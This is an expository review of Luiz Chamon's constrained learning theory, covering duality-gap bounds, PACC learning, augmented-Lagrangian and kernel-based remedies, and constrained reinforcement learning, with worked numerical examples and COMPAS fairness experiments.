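# How machine learning has received Luiz Chamon's constrained learning theory

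## What Chamon and his co-authors proved

Constrained learning is the branch of machine learning that trains models to meet stated requirements as well as predict accurately. A lender may want a credit model that approves men and women at similar rates, and an image classifier may have to stay accurate when someone tampers with the pixels. Engineers usually add a penalty for each violation to the training loss, with a weight chosen in advance, and try different weights until the results look acceptable. Classical learning theory can guarantee that the weighted total carries over from training data to new data, but not that any one requirement inside the total does. Constrained learning instead writes each requirement as a limit and looks for the best model that satisfies every limit.

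Luiz Chamon, an assistant professor of applied mathematics at École Polytechnique in France, developed much of the theory of when constrained learning can work, beginning with his doctorate at the University of Pennsylvania. In *The 5 W's and H of constrained learning*, a keynote at a 2025 workshop of the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, he argued for replacing an intelligence "supposed to implicitly emerge from data" with an "engineered intelligence" that explicitly does what people want.

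The technical claim behind this position comes from Chamon's doctoral thesis, *Constrained Learning And Inference* (2020), which concludes that anyone who can handle ordinary learning tasks can also handle tasks with requirements. How far that holds depends on the conditions attached to the theorems in two papers.

### The constrained problem and its dual

In *Constrained Learning with Non-Convex Losses* (2021), Chamon, Paternain and colleagues tested their method on COMPAS, a set of criminal-justice records from the news organization ProPublica, where the task is to predict who will reoffend. An ordinary classifier predicted that 38.4% of all people in the test set would reoffend, but 52.2% of African-Americans. For fairness, they required the predicted rate in each of four racial groups to be at most one percentage point above the overall predicted rate.

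Write $f_\theta$ for a model with parameters $\theta$, $\ell_0$ for the main loss, and $\ell_i$ for the loss that measures requirement $i$, with limit $c_i$. The constrained learning problem is

$$P^\star=\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}[\ell_0(f_\theta(x),y)]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell_i(f_\theta(x),y)]\le c_i,\quad i=1,\dots,m.$$

In the COMPAS case, $\ell_0$ measures prediction error, $m=4$, and every $c_i$ is 0.01. The averages are taken over the whole data distribution, which nobody observes, and each requirement may have its own distribution, which here covers one racial group. *Everywhere Learning* (Boero, Hounie and colleagues, 2026), which Chamon co-wrote, points out that because the requirements apply to averages, a model can satisfy them and still fail badly in some region of the data.

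The Lagrangian folds the requirements into one expression, with a multiplier $\mu_i\ge 0$ on each:

$$L(\theta,\mu)=\mathbb{E}[\ell_0]+\sum_{i=1}^m \mu_i\big(\mathbb{E}[\ell_i]-c_i\big).$$

For fixed multipliers $\mu$, minimizing $L$ over $\theta$ is ordinary training with a penalty, and the minimum is $d(\mu)$. The dual problem is to find the multipliers that maximize $d(\mu)$, and its value is $D^\star=\max_{\mu\ge 0}d(\mu)$. This value never exceeds $P^\star$, because for a feasible model every bracket is zero or negative, so the Lagrangian is at most the model's own loss. If $D^\star=P^\star$, the duality gap is zero and solving the dual problem gives the optimal value of the constrained problem. If the gap is positive, there may be no multipliers that lead to a good feasible model.

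The primal-dual algorithm starts with every multiplier at zero. In each round it trains the model on the Lagrangian with the current multipliers, measures the sample average $\hat\ell_i$ of each requirement's loss, and updates

$$\mu_i\leftarrow\max\{0,\ \mu_i+\eta(\hat\ell_i-c_i)\},$$

where $\eta$ is a step size. The unconstrained COMPAS classifier put African-Americans 13.8 points above the overall rate, a violation of 0.128 once the 0.01 allowance is subtracted. With $\eta=0.1$ that group's multiplier would rise from 0 to 0.0128, and the next round of training would weigh the requirement slightly more. Once the group's rate falls below the limit, the multiplier starts to shrink again.

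The function $d$ is concave for any model because it is a minimum of functions linear in $\mu$, so the search over multipliers is easy. The difficulty is all in the training step. In an image-classification experiment with a robustness requirement, Chamon and colleagues saw the multiplier climb above 200 early in training and finish between 0 and 0.5, whereas a fixed penalty would have stayed the same throughout. Their method needed two to five times as many passes over the data as standard training on tampered images.

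### From convex to non-convex losses

Chamon and Ribeiro (2020) had earlier defined success for constrained learning in *Probably Approximately Correct Constrained Learning*. They started from the classical standard, PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning, in which a learner with enough samples gets within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible loss with probability at least $1-\delta$. PACC learning also requires, with that same probability, that the model violate no constraint by more than $\varepsilon$. Near-PACC learning allows a further fixed gap, $\varepsilon_0$, from the optimal loss, which more data cannot reduce. This allowance applies only to the objective, so more data still brings the model closer to satisfying the constraints.

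The 2021 paper tightened the optimality condition in this definition. The 2020 version only required the model's loss to be at most $P^\star+\varepsilon$, or $P^\star+\varepsilon_0+\varepsilon$ in the near-PACC case. The 2021 version required the loss to be within $\varepsilon_0+\varepsilon$ of $P^\star$, whether above or below, because a model that slightly breaks its limits can reach a loss below $P^\star$ and look better than it should.

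Chamon and Ribeiro proved that the dual problem is a near-PACC learner when the losses and the underlying class of functions are convex. The losses need only be convex in the model's output, not in its weights, so neural networks trained with squared error or cross-entropy qualify. In their experiment on income data, switching the person's gender changed a small network's prediction for around 8% of test cases, and for under 1% after constrained training.

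That theorem does not cover the COMPAS requirement, which counts predictions above a threshold. The count is not convex, because each prediction's contribution jumps from 0 to 1 at the threshold. Chamon and Ribeiro expected that duality results for other non-convex problems would extend the theory to such cases, and the 2021 paper extended it. The journal version was published in March 2023 and had 21 citations in August 2026, according to the research portal of the Institut Polytechnique de Paris.

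The later paper also undercut one of the earlier results. Chamon and Ribeiro had a theorem saying that the obvious recipe works: replace every average by a sample average, impose the limits on the sample, and minimize. Chamon and colleagues gave an example in which this recipe fails almost surely. There are two candidate models, $\theta=(1,1)$ with a true loss of 1/16 and $\theta=(1,0)$ with a true loss of 1/8. On the full distribution both models satisfy both requirements, so $(1,1)$ is the right answer. On a sample the requirements become

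$$\theta_1\ge 1+\bar\tau\,\theta_2\quad\text{and}\quad \theta_2\le 1+\bar\tau\,\theta_1,$$

where $\bar\tau$ is the sample average of a random quantity spread evenly between −1/2 and 1/2. If $\bar\tau$ is positive, $(1,1)$ breaks the limit on $\theta_1$. If $\bar\tau$ is negative, it breaks the limit on $\theta_2$. It survives only when $\bar\tau$ is exactly zero, which has probability zero. The recipe therefore picks $(1,0)$, at twice the best loss, and more data does not help.

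The stricter definition doesn't explain the reversal, since a loss of 1/8 also fails the 2020 test. The example is a counterexample to the 2020 theorem as written. It is a delicate one, because both requirements share the same random draws; with separate samples, $(1,1)$ would remain feasible about a quarter of the time. Neither model meets the limit on $\theta_1$ with room to spare, so the example also falls outside the conditions of the dual theorem. Solving the dual problem by hand gives the same wrong value, about 1/8, whenever $\bar\tau$ is positive. The example is therefore good evidence against imposing tight requirements directly on samples, but not evidence that the dual method would have done better there.

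### Three steps to a bound

The proof for non-convex losses begins in the closed convex hull of the parametrization, which consists of all weighted averages of functions the architecture can represent, together with their limits. The duality gap is zero in this much larger space.

To see why, suppose one classifier is accurate but skewed and another is even-handed but less accurate. A third classifier can combine them by using the accurate one in one region of the input space and the even-handed one everywhere else. If no single input has positive probability, Lyapunov's convexity theorem implies that for any share, say 30%, some region contains exactly that share of every average loss of both classifiers. If the accurate classifier is used in that region, each average loss of the combined classifier is exactly 30% of the accurate classifier's loss plus 70% of the even-handed one's. The set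 of loss levels that some function can achieve is therefore convex, even though the losses themselves are not. A plane can touch this set at the constrained optimum, and its slopes are the multipliers that close the gap. The same group had used a related argument in 2019 to prove a zero gap for reinforcement-learning policies.

Real models have finitely many parameters, and restricting the search to them introduces an error. Let $\nu$ bound the average distance from any function in the hull to the nearest function the architecture can represent, and let $M$ bound how fast a loss can change as the model's output changes. Replacing an ideal function with a representable one then changes each loss by at most $M\nu$. This affects the objective directly, and also through the requirements in proportion to their multipliers, because a multiplier measures how much the objective worsens when its limit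 tightens. The total error is at most $(1+\lVert\mu\rVert_1)M\nu$, where $\lVert\mu\rVert_1$ is the sum of the multipliers in a slightly tightened version of the problem.

Finite data adds an error with the same structure. Let $\zeta$ be the largest difference between a sample average and the true average, over all models in the parametrization and all the losses. For model classes of limited complexity, $\zeta$ shrinks like $1/\sqrt N$ with the number of samples $N$. Its size usually depends most on the loss with the fewest samples, which is a problem for fairness requirements because they often concern a minority group with few records.

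The order of the steps matters. Passing to samples before parametrizing would require the huge function space to be learnable from data, and in general it isn't. Starting from the parametrized problem would give no reason to expect a small duality gap.

Added together, the errors give the main theorem:

$$|P^\star-\hat D^\star|\le(1+\Delta)(M\nu+\zeta).$$

Here $P^\star$ is the lowest loss any feasible model in the parametrization can achieve on the true distribution, and $\hat D^\star$ is the value of the dual problem computed from samples. $\Delta$ is the largest sum of optimal multipliers among the dual problems in the proof, and indicates how much the requirements raise the loss. With $m$ requirements, the bound holds with probability at least $1-(3m+2)\delta$, which is $1-14\delta$ for four requirements.

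If $M=1$, $\nu=0.02$, $\zeta=0.03$ and $\Delta=4$, the bound is $5\times(0.02+0.03)=0.25$, which is loose if losses run from 0 to 1. With enough data to make $\zeta$ effectively zero, and $\Delta$ held fixed, the bound falls to $5\times0.02=0.10$, and more data cannot reduce it further. A richer architecture would lower $\nu$, but it usually raises $\zeta$ at a given sample size. Relaxing the requirements would lower $\Delta$.

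Rahimi, Pougkakiotis and Kalogerias (2026), in *Constrained Learning with Universally Learnable Concept Classes*, trace this residual to two conflicting requirements of the method. A zero gap requires a class of functions large enough to allow free splicing, while learning from samples requires a small class. Earlier work used a single fixed class for both purposes, which left a constant that these authors and others have since tried to remove.

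### What the theorem requires

For non-convex losses the main conditions are these:

- Strict feasibility: some model meets every requirement with a margin $\xi$ to spare on the sample, and with a margin of $M\nu+\xi$ on the true distribution.
- Non-atomic data: within each class label, no single input has positive probability.
- A decomposable function space: splicing two functions from the convex hull gives another function in the hull.
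- Uniform convergence: sample averages approach true averages for all models in the parametrization at once.
- Exact minimization of the Lagrangian: the theorem concerns global minimizers, not whatever point training happens to reach.

The conditions on atoms and splicing are unnecessary when the losses are convex. The theorem as stated above also assumes a finite set of labels, and regression requires an additional continuity condition.

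Strict feasibility caps $\Delta$ at $B/\xi$, where $B$ is the range of the losses, but this cap can be weak, as it is for the COMPAS requirement. The four groups make up the whole population, so their rates average out to the overall rate, and no classifier can hold all four below it. The margin can therefore be at most the 0.01 allowance, and $M\nu$ and $\xi$ both have to fit within it. For losses with a range of 1, the cap on $\Delta$ is then at least 100. The value $M\nu=0.02$ from the worked example would be too large on its own.

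Requiring exact parity between groups leaves no margin. In *Learning with Statistical Equality Constraints*, Barthakur and Chamon (2025) observe that the earlier guarantees do not cover equality constraints, and they give new conditions for them. Rahimi and colleagues object more broadly that the margin depends on the data distribution, so the number of samples needed does too, although the PACC definition is worded as if one number worked for every distribution. This objection seems right, and it means that a practitioner can't determine a sufficient sample size without already knowing something about the problem.

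The COMPAS experiment also fits other conditions of the theorem poorly. The records consist of categories and whole numbers, so single inputs have positive probability, and a threshold count has no finite $M$. Chamon and colleagues trained on a smooth approximation to the threshold and bounded the extra error by assuming that no training example falls too close to the cutoff. The experiment is better read as a demonstration of the algorithm than as an instance of the theorem.

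The constrained classifier did fairly well on those terms. Its predicted rate for African-Americans ended 1.5 points above the average, against a limit of 1, and its accuracy barely differed from the unconstrained classifier's 68.5%. But it disproportionately missed reoffenders among African-Americans, whereas the unconstrained classifier had done so among Caucasians.

When all its conditions hold, the theorem guarantees that at least one minimizer of the sample Lagrangian, at the optimal multipliers, exceeds each limit by no more than the sampling error. The same Lagrangian may have other minimizers that break the requirements, and the theorem does not guarantee that training will find a feasible one. Boero and colleagues state the same caveat for their own result on requirements that must hold at almost every data point.

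The guarantee for the algorithm has a similar gap. If every round of training comes within $\rho$ of the global minimum, the final value of the Lagrangian is close to $P^\star$, but Chamon and colleagues state that the final model itself may be neither near-optimal nor approximately feasible. Their guarantee on both the loss and the requirements holds on average over a random choice of model from all the rounds of training.

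## Whether the theory yields a single model that meets its requirements

A random choice among all the models seen in training is awkward to deploy. A problem with one variable shows why the randomness does more than make the proof easier.

### A case where no multiplier works

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, use the example to argue against fixed penalties, but it poses just as much of a problem for multipliers. The task is to choose $x$ between 0 and $\pi/2$ to minimize $\cos x$ while keeping $\sin x$ at or below a limit, say 0.6. Since $\cos x$ falls as $x$ grows, the answer is the largest permitted $x$, about 0.644, where $\cos x=0.8$.

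With a multiplier $\mu\ge 0$ on the requirement, the function to minimize is $\cos x+\mu(\sin x-0.6)$. It is concave on the interval, so its minimum lies at an endpoint. Its value is $1-0.6\mu$ at $x=0$ and $0.4\mu$ at $x=\pi/2$. If $\mu<1$, the minimizer is $\pi/2$, where $\sin x=1$, well above the limit of 0.6. If $\mu>1$, the minimizer is 0, which is feasible but has the largest cosine on the interval. If $\mu=1$, both endpoints are minimizers. No multiplier therefore yields the constrained solution, $x\approx 0.644$. The best dual value is 0.4, at $\mu=1$, so the duality gap is $0.8-0.4=0.4$.

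The primal-dual algorithm does not converge on this problem. With a step size of 0.1, the multiplier rises by 0.04 in each round that picks $\pi/2$ and falls by 0.06 in each round that picks 0. It eventually stays near 1 while $x$ keeps switching between 0 and $\pi/2$, with about 60% of the rounds at $\pi/2$. A random draw from those rounds has an average sine of 0.6 and an average cosine of 0.4, which matches the dual value and is better than any feasible $x$ achieves. But each draw has a sine of either 0 or 1. Policies in reinforcement learning can fail in the same way.

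A richer model can get the same result without randomness. Suppose that $x$ may depend on an input $z$, spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that the requirement concerns the average sine over all inputs. One fixed function can then return $\pi/2$ whenever $z$ is below 0.6 and 0 otherwise. Its average sine is 0.6 and its average cosine is 0.4, so the best constrained value drops to the dual value, which closes the gap. A network that can switch sharply near $z=0.6$ comes close to this function. A network that can't switch sharply enough keeps part of the gap, and training it may still lead to one of the two bad outcomes.

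Papers on constrained learning can seem to contradict one another about strong duality because they consider different problems. Boero, Hounie and Ribeiro (2025) write in *AL-COLE* that the non-convexity of neural networks "prevents strong duality", which is true of the problem over a network's weights. That problem corresponds to choosing the single number $x$. Rahimi and colleagues prove that strong duality holds without any convexity for a problem over a vast space of functions, which corresponds to letting $x$ vary freely with $z$. The practical question is how much of the second result holds for a network that someone can train.

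### Rich networks and the last iterate

In *Near-Optimal Solutions of Constrained Learning Problems* (2024), Elenter, Chamon and Ribeiro concede that dual methods "cannot guarantee that their outcome is feasible" unless the user chooses at random among the models from different rounds of training. They consider this impractical because it requires storing a growing collection of models, and ethically troubling because a randomized decision is harder to explain. In one of their fairness experiments, the model violated at least one requirement in 85% of the iterations shown, even after its accuracy had settled. Yet practitioners routinely keep the model from the last iteration and find that it works well.

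To explain this, Elenter and colleagues assume that all the losses are convex in the model's output and that the main loss is strongly convex, meaning it curves upward at least as fast as some fixed parabola. In the large function space, the Lagrangian then has exactly one minimizer for each choice of multipliers, so the kind of tie seen in the cosine example cannot occur. At the best multipliers, that minimizer is the constrained solution. A network that can approximate every function in the space should also come close to that solution.

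Two errors separate the network from the ideal. The network has slightly different best multipliers from the function space, and even at the same multipliers its minimizer is a slightly different function. Elenter and colleagues bound both. If $f_\theta$ is any minimizer of the network's Lagrangian at its best multipliers, and $\phi^\star$ is the ideal solution, then

$$\max_i\big|\mathbb{E}[\ell_i(f_\theta)]-\mathbb{E}[\ell_i(\phi^\star)]\big|\le M\big[1+\kappa_1\kappa_0(1+\Delta)\big]\sqrt{\frac{2mM\nu}{s}\,(1+\lVert\mu\rVert_1)}.$$

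Here $s$ is the curvature of the main loss, $\kappa_0$ measures the sharpest curvature of any loss relative to $s$, and $\kappa_1$ is large when the requirements are nearly redundant. As before, $\nu$ is the approximation error of the architecture, $\lVert\mu\rVert_1$ is the sum of the network's multipliers, and $\Delta$ is the larger of that sum and its counterpart in the function space. Since $\phi^\star$ is feasible, the right-hand side also bounds how far the network can exceed any limit.

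This bound improves on the 2021 theorem because it covers every minimizer, whereas the theorem guaranteed only that at least one would be nearly feasible. It also implies that a larger network makes the constrained problem easier to solve as well as easier to approximate.

The bound is very weak as a certificate, though. With the values from the earlier worked example ($M=1$, $\nu=0.02$ and multipliers that sum to 4), a single requirement, $s=1$ and the best possible conditioning ($\kappa_0=\kappa_1=1$), it is $6\times\sqrt{0.2}\approx 2.7$, which is uninformative because the losses only run from 0 to 1. Bringing it down to 0.1 would take a $\nu$ of about 0.00003. Because of the square root, halving the possible violation requires an architecture with a quarter of the approximation error. The theorem is more useful for explaining why larger networks behave well than for choosing a network's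 size.

Its conditions are also narrower than those of the 2021 theorem. The requirements must be convex, which excludes any that count predictions above a threshold, such as the COMPAS rate requirement. Some function must satisfy every requirement with more slack than the Lagrangian minimizers have, and the requirements must respond independently to small changes in the solution. Elenter and colleagues admit that a practitioner has little control over whether this last condition holds.

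The theorem does not quite cover the last iterate. It applies to minimizers at the optimal multipliers. An extension covers the best multipliers reached during training, which may not be the last ones, with extra terms for the step size and imperfect minimization. The analysis also leaves out the error from training on a finite dataset.

The evidence for the last iterate itself is experimental. Elenter and colleagues trained a small two-layer network on COMPAS and required its predictions to change little when a person's recorded gender or race changed. The last iterate and a random choice among iterates had similar accuracy and similar violations. With richer models, the last iterate's violations fell by up to a factor of ten. However, they controlled richness by applying a random projection to the input data, which removes information from the data as well as limiting what the network can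 represent. The experiment therefore supports the predicted trend but doesn't isolate its cause.

### Closing the gap with a quadratic term

Boero and colleagues, also at the University of Pennsylvania, leave the network alone and change the Lagrangian. Write $g$ for the amount by which a model exceeds a limit, negative when there is slack. The ordinary Lagrangian adds $\mu g$ to the objective. The augmented Lagrangian adds

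$$\mu g+\alpha g^2\ \text{ if }\ \mu+2\alpha g\ge 0,\qquad -\frac{\mu^2}{4\alpha}\ \text{ otherwise},$$

where $\alpha>0$ sets the strength of the quadratic term. Large violations become disproportionately expensive, and beyond a certain point extra slack earns no further reward.

Setting $\mu=0.75$ and $\alpha=5$ gives the correct solution in the cosine example. The augmented Lagrangian has its minimum over the interval at $x=0.644$, where it is about 0.80, compared with 0.97 at $x=0$ and 1.10 at $x=\pi/2$. The dual value is now 0.8, and this closes the gap without randomness or a richer class of models. Ramirez and colleagues ran an equivalent method on the example with eight limits from 0.1 to 0.8 and recovered the correct $x$ every time.

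Boero and colleagues prove that the same thing happens in constrained learning, under conditions discussed below. With high probability, the trained model exceeds each limit by no more than the sampling error for that requirement, and its loss differs from $P^\star$ by at most

$$(2+\Delta_\mu)\zeta+\Delta_\alpha m\zeta^2,$$

where $\zeta$ is the largest sampling error, and $\Delta_\mu$ and $\Delta_\alpha$ are the larger of the population and sample values of the multiplier sum and of $\alpha$. The approximation error $\nu$ has disappeared. With one requirement, $\zeta=0.03$, $\Delta_\mu=4$ and $\Delta_\alpha=5$, the bound is about 0.18, and it goes to zero as $\zeta$ does. The 2021 bound got stuck at 0.10 in the corresponding example. This is why Boero and colleagues can claim PACC learning where earlier results reached only near-PACC.

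This requires a different set of assumptions. For the gap to close, the models that are nearly feasible and have a low enough loss must form a compact set, so that the weights cannot grow without bound while the model still meets those conditions. Networks with the common ReLU activation and unrestricted weights do not satisfy this requirement, because doubling the weights and bias going into a unit and halving the weights coming out leaves the function unchanged, and this can be repeated indefinitely. A cap on the size of the weights would solve that problem.

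The conditions that keep the multipliers finite are harder to meet. The losses must be twice differentiable in the weights, the active requirements must have linearly independent gradients at the solution, and the Lagrangian must curve strictly upward in every direction the requirements leave open. Boero and colleagues call the last two conditions less transparent and note that authors typically just assume them. In a network with many more weights than its task needs, the weights can usually move in some directions without changing the function. The Lagrangian is flat in those directions, so the curvature condition fails. The conditions of AL-CoLe, the method of Boero and colleagues, are therefore easier to believe for a small network, whereas the repair by Elenter and colleagues requires a very rich one.

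The bound's $\Delta_\mu$ and $\Delta_\alpha$ depend partly on the sample, so more data drives the error to zero only if they stay bounded as the dataset grows. The two-model counterexample from the 2021 paper shows how this can fail. The better model breaks a sample requirement by a tiny amount $\bar\tau$, and the multiplier needed to exclude it grows roughly like $1/\bar\tau$, so the product of the multiplier and the sampling error never vanishes. The example doesn't refute AL-CoLe, whose smoothness conditions don't apply to two isolated models, but it does show how much the error bound depends on the multipliers staying bounded.

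AL-CoLe has a more useful guarantee for a single model than ordinary dual training. If each round gets closer and closer to the global minimum of the augmented Lagrangian, and the multipliers and $\alpha$ approach their best dual value with $\alpha$ slightly larger than necessary, the models become feasible in the limit without averaging. If the multipliers also stay bounded, the models approach the optimal loss. As with the earlier results, nobody can check that a real network has reached a global minimum.

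Boero and colleagues tested the method on COMPAS with the same kind of fairness requirement that Elenter and colleagues used. The multipliers oscillated less than under the ordinary Lagrangian, and the last iterate was slightly more accurate and came closer to meeting the requirements. They also report that the share of predictions that change when a person's gender is changed fell from 7.6% to 1.5%. They do not name the baseline in the sentence with these figures. It is most likely the ordinary Lagrangian, because the previous sentence compares the last iterates of the two constrained methods, but it could be the unconstrained classifier that also appears in the accompanying chart.

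Even on that reading, the fall is not evidence that AL-CoLe finds better trade-offs, because randomizing over the ordinary method's iterates gave comparable accuracy and fairness. AL-CoLe achieved this performance with a single model that someone could deploy. Both methods also used the same hyperparameters, and a separately tuned ordinary Lagrangian might have oscillated less.

### An outside critique and its remedy

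Rahimi and colleagues, at Yale and King's College London, set out to remove the constant that a fixed class of models leaves in the earlier bounds. They also explain that removing it would not be enough, because without convexity the best multipliers determine only an average of constraint values over several minimizers. In the cosine example, the two minimizers at $\mu=1$ have violations of 0.4 and −0.6, and the dual problem determines only that some mixture of the two averages to zero. Rahimi and colleagues credit this observation to earlier work on fair classification, which returned randomized classifiers for this reason. Their contribution is to measure the obstruction and identify when it vanishes.

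Their remedy uses two classes of functions. They pose the ideal problem over a kernel space, whose members are built from weighted similarities to chosen points. With a suitable kernel, such as the Gaussian, this space comes arbitrarily close to every function in a much larger space where functions can be freely spliced together, and it inherits that space's zero duality gap. This step draws on duality results that Kalogerias and Pougkakiotis, two of the three authors, had been developing since 2022. The learner searches only kernel functions up to a size limit that grows slowly with the number of samples $n$, for instance like $n^{1/4}$. This class therefore stays learnable at every sample size and still covers the whole kernel space in the limit.

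The method learns the optimal value exactly. If functions of moderate size also approach the optimum easily enough, the number of samples needed grows roughly like $1/\varepsilon^4$, where $\varepsilon$ is the error, so halving the error takes about sixteen times as much data.

Feasibility is harder to guarantee. Rahimi and colleagues define a "closure-realization gap" as the largest distance from an average constraint value that the dual problem permits to the nearest value that a single minimizer achieves. In the original cosine problem, the permitted averages run from −0.6 to 0.4, and the gap is 0.5, the distance from the midpoint, −0.1, to either end. When the dual function has no kink at the best multipliers, the gap is zero and the method is a full PACC learner. Otherwise, the gap limits what the theorem can guarantee about any single model.

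They construct an example where this limit applies. The inputs lie between 0 and 1, and at the best multiplier the kernel space has just two minimizers, both constant functions. One has a constraint value of −1/4 and the other +1/4. A function spliced from the two could average these values to zero, but it would be discontinuous, and the kernel space contains only continuous functions. Nothing in the learning rule favors the feasible constant, and if it returns the other one, the violation tends to 1/4 as the amount of data grows.

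Rahimi and colleagues present the closure-realization gap as a property of the problem and not of a modeling choice, but their appendix qualifies this. If the permitted size of the functions grew faster, the learner could imitate a splice and push the violation below 1/4. The observed violation therefore still depends partly on how one sets up the search, although this dependence is much better understood than in the earlier bounds.

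The feasibility result also needs a "recovery condition", under which the minimizers found from samples approach those of the true problem. Rahimi and colleagues give one general test for this condition, which works only when the closure-realization gap is zero. They verified the 1/4 example by hand. Even where the test applies, their bound on the distance between the two sets of minimizers shrinks only like $1/(\log n)^2$ at the growth rate they use in their examples, so going from a thousand samples to a million would cut the bound to about a quarter. They don't know whether convergence is really this slow or whether the slow rate comes from their proof.

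A theorem now partly supports their point about hidden dependence on the data distribution. They prove that no fixed number of samples lets a learner over these kernel spaces come within 1/32 of the optimum with probability 7/8 for every distribution, even when the requirement is trivial. The proof relies on the unlimited capacity of the kernel space, so it doesn't apply to a network of fixed size. Rahimi and colleagues say they know of no proof that dependence on the feasibility margin is unavoidable.

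Rahimi and colleagues object that AL-CoLe's second-order conditions are restrictive, that its guarantees still depend on the distribution, and that users must tune $\alpha$ alongside the multipliers, which can make the optimization ill-conditioned. The first objection seems the most serious, because of the flat directions discussed above. Their own method also depends on the distribution, so the second objection is hardly specific to AL-CoLe. Their alternative relies on the ordinary Lagrangian already having a zero gap over a kernel space, which is little help to someone with a fixed neural network, the case AL-CoLe addresses. They expect their approach to extend beyond kernels but have not shown it, and they leave a practical training algorithm to future work.

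### Requirements that must hold exactly

None of these repairs covers a requirement such as exactly equal prediction rates for two groups. Such an equality can be written as two inequalities, with the difference in rates at most zero and at least zero. But Elenter and colleagues and Rahimi and colleagues require a model that satisfies both inequalities strictly, and no model can. The gradients of the two inequalities are also exact opposites, so they fail the independence condition in AL-CoLe. And raising both multipliers by the same amount leaves the ordinary Lagrangian unchanged, so their sum has no upper bound.

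Allowing a small tolerance restores the margin, as in the COMPAS experiment, but cutting the tolerance to a tenth raises the 2021 theorem's cap on the multipliers about tenfold. The older bounds therefore become useless well before the tolerance reaches zero. Barthakur and Chamon's 2025 conditions for equality constraints treat exact requirements separately.

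## Constrained reinforcement learning and language-model alignment

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts repeatedly, and each action affects the situations it meets later, whereas a lender's decision about one applicant rarely changes who applies next. In *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019), Paternain, Chamon and colleagues proved that the duality gap is zero for constrained reinforcement learning, two years before the theorem for non-convex losses in supervised learning.

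A policy $\pi$ sets the probability of each action $a$ in each state $s$. Each reward $r_i$ adds up over time to a value

$$V_i(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r_i(s_t,a_t)\Big],$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The task is to maximize $V_0$ while keeping every other $V_i$ at or above a level $c_i$. The Lagrangian adds $\lambda_i(V_i-c_i)$ for each requirement, with $\lambda_i\ge 0$ as its multiplier.

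### Why the gap is zero

Long-run rewards are not linear in the policy. Suppose an agent earns a reward only if it walks through two doors in a row. One policy always walks through, and another always turns back. A policy that averages their action probabilities has a 1/2 chance of walking through each door it reaches, so it earns the reward with probability 1/4, whereas the average of the two original policies' probabilities of earning it is 1/2.

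Paternain and colleagues get around this by describing a policy through how often it visits each state and takes each action there. If $p^t_\pi(s,a)$ is the probability of state $s$ and action $a$ at time $t$, the discounted visit frequency, or occupation measure, is

$$\rho(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t p^t_\pi(s,a).$$

Every value is linear in these frequencies, since $(1-\gamma)V_i$ is the average of $r_i$ under $\rho$. The set of frequencies that policies can produce is also convex, so for any two policies, some policy produces the average of their frequencies. In the door example, that policy walks through the first door half the time and always walks through the second when it gets there, because only the first of the two original policies ever reached the second door. It earns the reward with probability 1/2.

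It follows that if two policies achieve different values, some third policy achieves any weighted average of them. The best attainable $V_0$ is then a concave function of the levels $c_i$, so the gap is zero if the rewards are bounded and some policy meets every requirement with room to spare. In the supervised proof, Lyapunov's theorem establishes the corresponding convexity, but only for data in which no single input has positive probability. The reinforcement-learning proof has no such condition. Its key step, the convexity of the set of frequencies, comes from a 1988 paper by Vivek Borkar.

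A neural network can represent only some policies. If it can match any policy's action probabilities to within a total absolute error of $\varepsilon$ in every state, the visit frequencies of the two policies differ by at most $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. Paternain and colleagues call the resulting loss almost zero, but with $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $\gamma=0.99$ the bound is 1 out of a maximum of 2, so up to half of the agent's discounted time could go to different states and actions.

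Errors can accumulate on this scale. For example, an agent might earn 1 per step until it leaves a certain state for good, using a network that cannot reduce the probability of leaving below 0.005 per step, which corresponds to $\varepsilon=0.01$. The best policy earns a discounted total of 100, while the network's best earns about 67. The theorem as printed limits the loss here to 1 when no requirement binds. It appears to omit a further factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ from converting frequencies back into total rewards. With that factor, the limit is 100, the most the agent could earn.

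Paternain and colleagues themselves caution that many policy networks cannot approximate every policy, because they output only the mean of a distribution over actions and sometimes its variance. In their experiment, an agent had to cross a small grid to reach a goal while avoiding an unsafe bridge with 99% probability. The duality gap vanished when they maximized the Lagrangian exactly. It grew when they forced the policy to treat neighboring cells alike, and with very coarse groupings the agent never learned a successful policy.

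### A zero gap that does not yield a policy

The 2019 paper also concluded that fixed penalties and constraints are equivalent because they "trace the same Pareto front", the set of best possible trade-offs. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021), by the same four authors, gives an example showing that this equivalence can be of little use. An agent moves among three places. From the base, $R_0$, it must go to $R_1$ or $R_2$, and from either it can stay or return to base. It must spend at least a third of its time at each of $R_1$ and $R_2$, and otherwise as much time as possible at base.

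The agent can solve the problem by flipping a fair coin at every step. It then spends exactly a third of its time in each place, which is the most time the requirements allow at the base.

With multipliers, the agent in effect earns 1 for each step at base, $\lambda_1$ for each step at $R_1$ and $\lambda_2$ for each step at $R_2$, less a constant. If both multipliers are below 1, the best policy spends half the time at base, which leaves too little time for the other two places. If either multiplier exceeds 1, the best policy stays forever at the place with the larger one. If both equal 1, every policy earns the same. The dual value there is $1-\tfrac13-\tfrac13=\tfrac13$, which matches the best constrained value, so the gap is zero, consistent with the theorem. But the optimal multipliers do not help find the coin-flip policy.

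In the cosine example, the constrained solution did not minimize the Lagrangian at any multiplier. Here it does maximize the Lagrangian, but so does every other policy. The fractions of time spent at the three places always sum to one, so the set of trade-offs is flat, and any weights that break the tie push the agent to a corner of that set. The 2019 claim is therefore correct about which trade-offs exist but misleading about what training with a penalty will find.

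Calvo-Fullana and colleagues argue that such ties are widespread. An unconstrained problem always has a deterministic optimal policy, but a constrained problem often needs a random one. When it does, at least two policies must tie at the optimal multipliers. This argument is convincing, and it makes a zero duality gap weaker evidence for a usable policy than the 2019 paper suggested.

Their remedy is to add the multipliers to the state. During training, the policy receives randomly chosen multipliers along with the ordinary state and learns the best behavior for each combination. After deployment, the agent keeps updating the multipliers in the usual way, with step size $\eta$, using its average rewards over each recent stretch of steps. Each multiplier thus tracks how far the agent has fallen behind on a requirement, and a large enough deficit changes the agent's behavior. In the three-place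 problem, the agent switches between policies that each violate a requirement, but its average rewards over time satisfy all of them.

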